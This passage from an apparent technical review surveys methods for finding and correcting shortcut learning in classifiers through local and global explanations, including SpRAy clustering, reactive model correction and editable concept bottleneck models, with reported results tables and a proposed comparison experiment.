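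In one task, users had to detect a fault in a model's training data. For 10% of the people with high incomes, the data gave the average age of 38 instead of their true age. The users saw local explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. With 1,000 explained samples, simulated users were right 100% of the time. Real participants, who saw 1,000 explanations displayed in scatter plots, were right 67% of the time. Participants who saw only the model's predictions were right 41% of the time, so the explanations helped.

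Simulated users also did better with more explanations. They were right 63% of the time with one explained sample, 84% with ten and almost always with 100. Even an ideal reader may not be able to see a fault that affects part of a dataset in any single explanation, but the fault may be clear when many explanations appear together. This supports giving supervisors an overview. But Chen and colleagues studied only whether people could detect the fault, and did not use the answers to correct a model.

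Lee and colleagues built XMD, a tool that could support a study of correction. It shows people either the important words in one text or a ranking of words by their average attribution over all the texts that contain them. A person can reduce the importance of "muslims" in one post by clicking on it there, or in every post by clicking on it in the ranking. But the tests used existing annotations instead of real users, and they applied corrections to single texts only for sentiment and corrections to the ranking only for hate speech. On one unfamiliar set of hate speech posts, accuracy with the ranking was between 59.3% and 67.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 64.5% without guidance. The gains for sentiment were larger, but that could be due to the difference between the tasks.

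### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which people correct the same model locally and globally, with the same amount of time for each. Such an experiment would also have to vary the source of the knowledge and the loss separately, which gives four combinations:

| What people provide | Loss on each sample's explanation | Loss on average attributions |
|---|---|---|
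| Marks on individual samples | *ER-TEST* with rationales | Apparently untested |
| Knowledge about the whole task | *ER-TEST* with the word list | Erion and colleagues' gene graph |

The untested combination is easy to construct. If people mark "dreadful" as relevant in 80% of the reviews where it appears, 0.8 can be the target for the word's average attribution. Comparing the two columns would then show the effect of the loss, since both would use the same annotations, and comparing the two rows would show the effect of asking people for a different kind of knowledge.

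This experiment would work best on text or tabular data, where features keep their meaning across examples. It would need the usual controls, such as random targets and a shortcut that fails in the test set, as well as a model trained with extra labels that take the same annotation time as the explanations.

A direct comparison would need more than one dataset and more than one model. Kamp and colleagues supervised the attention of four language models on six datasets and found that the benefits varied with both the task and the model. The comparison would also need more than three runs per method. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, scores on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 3.4 points with guidance on input times gradient. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 45 runs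 per method.

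## What does each level miss, and can the two be combined?

Global guidance can miss errors that differ from sample to sample, while local guidance can miss errors in unannotated samples and shortcuts that no mask can separate from the object. Some methods combine the two levels, for example by grouping local explanations into a summary of the model or by applying one correction to many similar inputs.

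### Errors that cancel out

Attributions with opposite signs can cancel in an average. If the background's attribution is 0.6 in one photograph and −0.6 in another, and its target is zero, the mean squared loss per photograph is 0.36, but the squared loss on the average attribution is zero.

The loss on the average can never be the larger of the two if the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Squared and absolute errors are both convex. Let $a^1, \dots, a^n$ be a feature's attributions in $n$ samples, $t$ their shared target and $L$ the loss. By Jensen's inequality,

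$$L\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell} a^\ell,\; t\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell} L(a^\ell, t)$$

With squared error, the two sides differ unless the attribution is the same in every sample. With absolute error, they differ only if some attributions are above the target and others below.

Averaging absolute attributions, as Erion and colleagues do, prevents this cancellation. In the example, the mean becomes 0.6 and the loss on the average becomes 0.36. The model can then reach a target of zero only if the attribution is zero in every sample.

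Rare shortcuts still add little to a loss on the average attribution. If a shortcut appears in a share $p$ of the samples and has attribution $a$ in each of them, the mean per-sample loss is $pa^2$, but the loss on the average is $p^2a^2$. For a shortcut with an attribution of 0.6 in 1% of samples, the two losses are 0.0036 and 0.000036. A larger weight on the loss could compensate, but it would also strengthen the loss's effect on common features. Taking absolute values also hides whether a feature counts for or against a class, so a model could meet a target for using a symptom as evidence of a disease while treating it as evidence against the disease.

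### Faults that a summary hides

A global explanation can also mix valid and invalid evidence so closely that people fail to correct the model's fault. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested this with word clouds, one for each of the 30 features that a text classifier had learned. The researchers made the clouds with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes a score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Ten crowdworkers judged which class each cloud fitted. If the majority disagreed with how the model used a feature, the researchers switched that feature off for all inputs and retrained the last layer.

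One classifier had to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, and another had to detect abusive posts. The table shows the gap between the error rate for texts about men and the overall error rate, plus the same gap for texts about women. A lower total means less gender bias.

| Task | Who chose the features | False positive gap | False negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
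| Surgeon or nurse | Crowdworkers | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One strict annotator | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts | Nobody | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive posts | Crowdworkers | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive posts | One strict annotator | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowdworkers' choices made the abuse detector more biased. Many of its features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, and the crowdworkers left these features on. The strict annotator switched off every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced the bias but lowered F1 by four points, because the same features also detected abuse. A correction to a single post could penalise "girls" without penalising "terrible", but switching off a feature that detects both removes its response to both.

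FIND was more successful with a classifier of Christian and atheist newsgroup posts, which had learned the names of frequent posters. Switching off about 14 features raised the classifier's F1 on web pages about religion from 0.731 to 0.799.

### Corrections that apply only when needed

Even when people identify a shortcut correctly, removing it for every input can damage valid uses of the same feature. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recognises horses by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles are often striped, so deleting the concept direction for hurdles may also remove information about stripes, which the model needs to tell zebras from horses.

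They start from the test-time correction that Dreyer and colleagues compared with their penalty, which resets the activation along a concept direction to its average for images without the shortcut. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $a$ the activations for an image and $\bar a^-$ the average activations without the shortcut, the corrected activations are

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a - \bar a^-)$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, $a = (4, 3)$ and $\bar a^- = (1, 2)$, the result is $(1, 3)$. The reactive version first runs the image through the network as usual and checks a condition. It corrects the activations and reruns the later layers only if the condition holds. Bareeva and colleagues tested three conditions: the model predicts a class linked to the shortcut, a detector finds the shortcut in the image, or both.

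The table shows accuracy on photographs of skin lesions. The shortcuts were plasters, skin markers and reflections. For one test set, the researchers added a reflection to every image.

| Network | Test images | Never correct | Always correct | Class predicted | Shortcut detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No shortcut | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Added reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
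| VGG16 | No shortcut | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16 | Added reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No shortcut | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Added reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

Correcting every image lowered accuracy on images without a shortcut by 16 to 34 percentage points. Correcting only when both conditions were met kept the loss below one point. But on images with a reflection, VGG16 did much better when every image was corrected. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to the conditions sometimes failing to trigger the correction.

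The benefit also depends on the network. In another experiment, the researchers put a green box in a third of the training images of one kind of synthetic bird and labelled those images as the other kind. With both conditions in place, the correction raised ResNet-18's accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%. For VGG16, the share of attribution on the box fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, but accuracy on those images stayed at 27.3%.

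### Shortcuts that a mask cannot mark

Local guidance can also miss shortcuts. If a shortcut appears in 0.5% of the training images and people annotate 100 images at random, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 100 contains it. Annotating the examples the model is least certain about instead may not help, because of the narrative bias that Popordanoska and colleagues describe.

More masks would not help if the shortcut lies on the object itself, like the colours in ColoredMNIST. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a network on a version of this dataset. It got 100% of the training images right but only 23% of the test images. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the Grad-CAM map correctly highlighted the zero. The model had used the digit's colour instead of its shape, and a heat map cannot show which of the two a model used.

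They solve this by correcting the explanation at the level of concepts. One part of their model turns an image into a table with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, colour and material. A second part classifies the image from this table. Integrated gradients then give an attribution for each cell, so a person can mark "grey" as irrelevant and "cube" as relevant. The explanation loss is the same kind that other methods apply to pixels.

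To test this, Stammer and colleagues generated scenes of simple objects. In the three-class version, one class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was grey in every training image but could be any colour in the test images. The table shows test accuracy for this version and a harder one with seven classes. The researchers simulated the human feedback, using exact masks for the images and the true class rules for the tables.

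| Model | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Convolutional network, corrected with masks | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Object-table model | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Object-table model, corrected by concept | 91.3% | 95.0% |

With three classes, masks made the network focus on the right objects but hardly changed its accuracy. Correcting the object-table model's concepts raised its accuracy by 9.6 points. Before any correction, that model was 11.4 points more accurate than the convolutional network, so about half of the total difference comes from the architecture.

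Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule for the whole dataset, that the model should ignore grey. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. A rule against using any colour would probably have done more harm, since one of those classes is defined by a blue sphere and a yellow one.

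Like Liu and Avci's word list, the rule about grey is knowledge about the whole task that training enforces one sample at a time. The rule also requires a table column for the property it concerns. The table has no column for blur or brightness, so a penalty on a concept direction is more suitable for shortcuts like these.

### Grouping local explanations

A person can inspect only so many heat maps, and averaging them can hide the differences between them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, sort the maps into groups instead. Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, has four steps:

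1. Compute an LRP map for each image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link maps that resemble each other, and use spectral clustering to divide them into groups.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers that the clustering produces. A large gap indicates well-separated groups.

A person then looks at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For a classifier of horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one, on hurdles and other signs of riding in another, and on a source tag in the corner of the image in the other two. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse images. When the researchers pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

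SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps from all 20 classes of the dataset. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges.

Grouping also reduces the cancellation problem. Suppose group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ samples and has average attribution $\bar a_k$, and $\bar a$ is the average over all samples. Applying Jensen's inequality within the groups and then between them gives

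$$L(\bar a, t) \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,L(\bar a_k, t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_\ell L(a^\ell, t)$$

A loss on group averages is at least as strict as a loss on the overall average. If the photographs with attributions of 0.6 and −0.6 are in different groups, the group loss is 0.36, the same as the per-sample loss. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the groups only to find shortcuts, not to train a model.

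The source tag formed two groups because its position differed between portrait and landscape photographs. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies* (2025) deals with differences in position by first warping heat maps of brain scans to a standard brain template, so that each position corresponds to roughly the same anatomy in every patient. This alignment would not help with colour shortcuts, which have no distinctive location on a map.

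People still have to decide which groups are suspicious. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score to SpRAy for how clearly the groups separate, which helps rank them for inspection. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label whole groups of images by whether they contained a shortcut, as many correction methods require. They found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images were exceptions to the shortcut.

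The method that worked most consistently in their comparison needs no such labels. Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters images just enough to change the model's decision and adds the altered images to the training data. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person can compare each original with its altered version and accept or reject the change. This choice can also be based on a mask, by checking whether more of the change falls inside or outside the relevant region. The researchers also tested accepting changes at random, to check that any improvement comes from the feedback and not just the extra images.

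Other recent methods look for groups or patterns in the data instead of in the explanations. *SAGE* (2026) clusters the images of each class by their CLIP embeddings, the lists of numbers CLIP uses to represent them. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, the clusters matched the known shortcuts with over 90% purity, but they matched less closely on a third dataset. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose suspicious patterns and write each one as a rule that a program can check on any input. Both can reveal a possible shortcut, but finding one in the data does not prove that the classifier uses it.

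### Reusing corrections on similar inputs

Another way to extend local feedback is to store each correction and apply it again. This is easiest with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the model gets a wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and the model updates its prediction, but only for that image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) left open how such a model might learn from corrections to avoid similar mistakes.

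*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory to the model. For every corrected image, the memory stores the correction and the image's encoding, a list of numbers the model computes just before it predicts the concepts. When a new image arrives, the program finds the closest stored encoding and, if the distance is below a threshold, applies the same correction. A higher threshold reuses corrections more often but risks applying them where they don't fit, so the researchers choose the highest one that doesn't reduce accuracy on the training set.

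The table shows accuracy in three tests with simulated human corrections. The last column is for a model fine-tuned on the same corrected data.

| Task | No corrections | Stored corrections | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, distorted photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digits, one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digits, colour shortcut | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

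The memory worked very well on the images it applied to, raising accuracy on them from 5.0% to 88.7% in the bird test. But judging by the overall gains, it applied to only about 4% to 10% of the images in each test. The bird test was also fairly easy, because the new images were distorted copies of the corrected photographs. Fine-tuning did better on two of the three tasks, and by 13 points on the one with a colour shortcut. However, people can inspect a memory and delete a mistaken correction, which is hard to do after fine-tuning.

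The memory can also help people find mistakes the model makes with high confidence, which its own uncertainty would not reveal. Steinmann and colleagues flag images that resemble earlier mistakes. On the digits with a colour shortcut, this separated wrong from right predictions with an AUC of 83.4%, compared with 65.7% for the model's confidence. The method required a few examples without the shortcut.

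### Editing a concept once for all inputs

Reusing corrections helps when a model detects the wrong concepts in an image. If it detects the right concepts but makes the wrong prediction from them, people can change the rule that links concepts to predictions. For example, a model may detect a dog in a photograph and treat it as evidence for a table because every table in the training set had a dog beside it. Changing "dog" to "no dog" in that one photograph would make the label false, but removing the link between dogs and tables would correct this error for every input.

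*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) shows how to make such edits in an existing network. The method finds a direction for each concept from example images or from CLIP's representation of the concept's name. It then measures each image's activations along these directions and trains a linear layer to predict the class from them. To remove a shortcut, a person sets that concept's weight for the class to zero. They can then scale up the remaining positive weights to restore the original total. If "table" has weights of 2 for dog, 1 for wood and 1 for legs, removing dog and rescaling raises the other two to 2 each.

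Across ten tasks with shortcuts of this kind, accuracy was 65.6% before editing, 68.6% after removing the known shortcut, and 75.0% after also rescaling the weights. Fine-tuning on data from the test setting reached 85.9%, but the edits needed no new data.

The researchers also tested whether people could find the shortcuts. Thirty volunteers with experience in machine learning saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and chose which to remove. They did this for nine tasks without knowing the shortcuts and took 34 seconds per task on average.

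| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4% |
| Concepts chosen by people removed | 71.9% |
| Best concepts removed, chosen using test data | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on test data | 82.4% |

This is unusually direct evidence that people can improve a model through a global explanation, because real people gave the feedback and the random edits did not help. Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across tasks, but only eight improved it on every task. The table covers only the class whose weights people edited, so it would not show any harm to the other classes.

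A concept layer can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of this, reaching 68.0%, by adding a second path from the original activations to the prediction. But the shortcut can also affect the prediction through this path. In the tests with known shortcuts, removing a concept and rescaling the weights gained 5.8 points with the second path, compared with 9.3 without it. The volunteers' edits still worked about as well as before.

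Later methods change who makes the edits and how they take effect. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) uses a vision-language model instead of a person to correct the weights. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) estimates how a model would have turned out if it had been trained without a certain concept. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), experts remove unwanted concepts, and the model is then retrained to match their preferences.

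All of these edits depend on the prediction passing through the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) examined models in which other information can bypass the concepts. The less information bypassed them, by the paper's own measure, the more the predictions changed when people corrected a concept. The source of the concepts also matters. In the 2026 benchmark *Measuring What Matters*, correcting individual concepts made most models more accurate when the concepts came from the task's true rules or from a discovery method, but could make models less accurate when the concepts were generated automatically.
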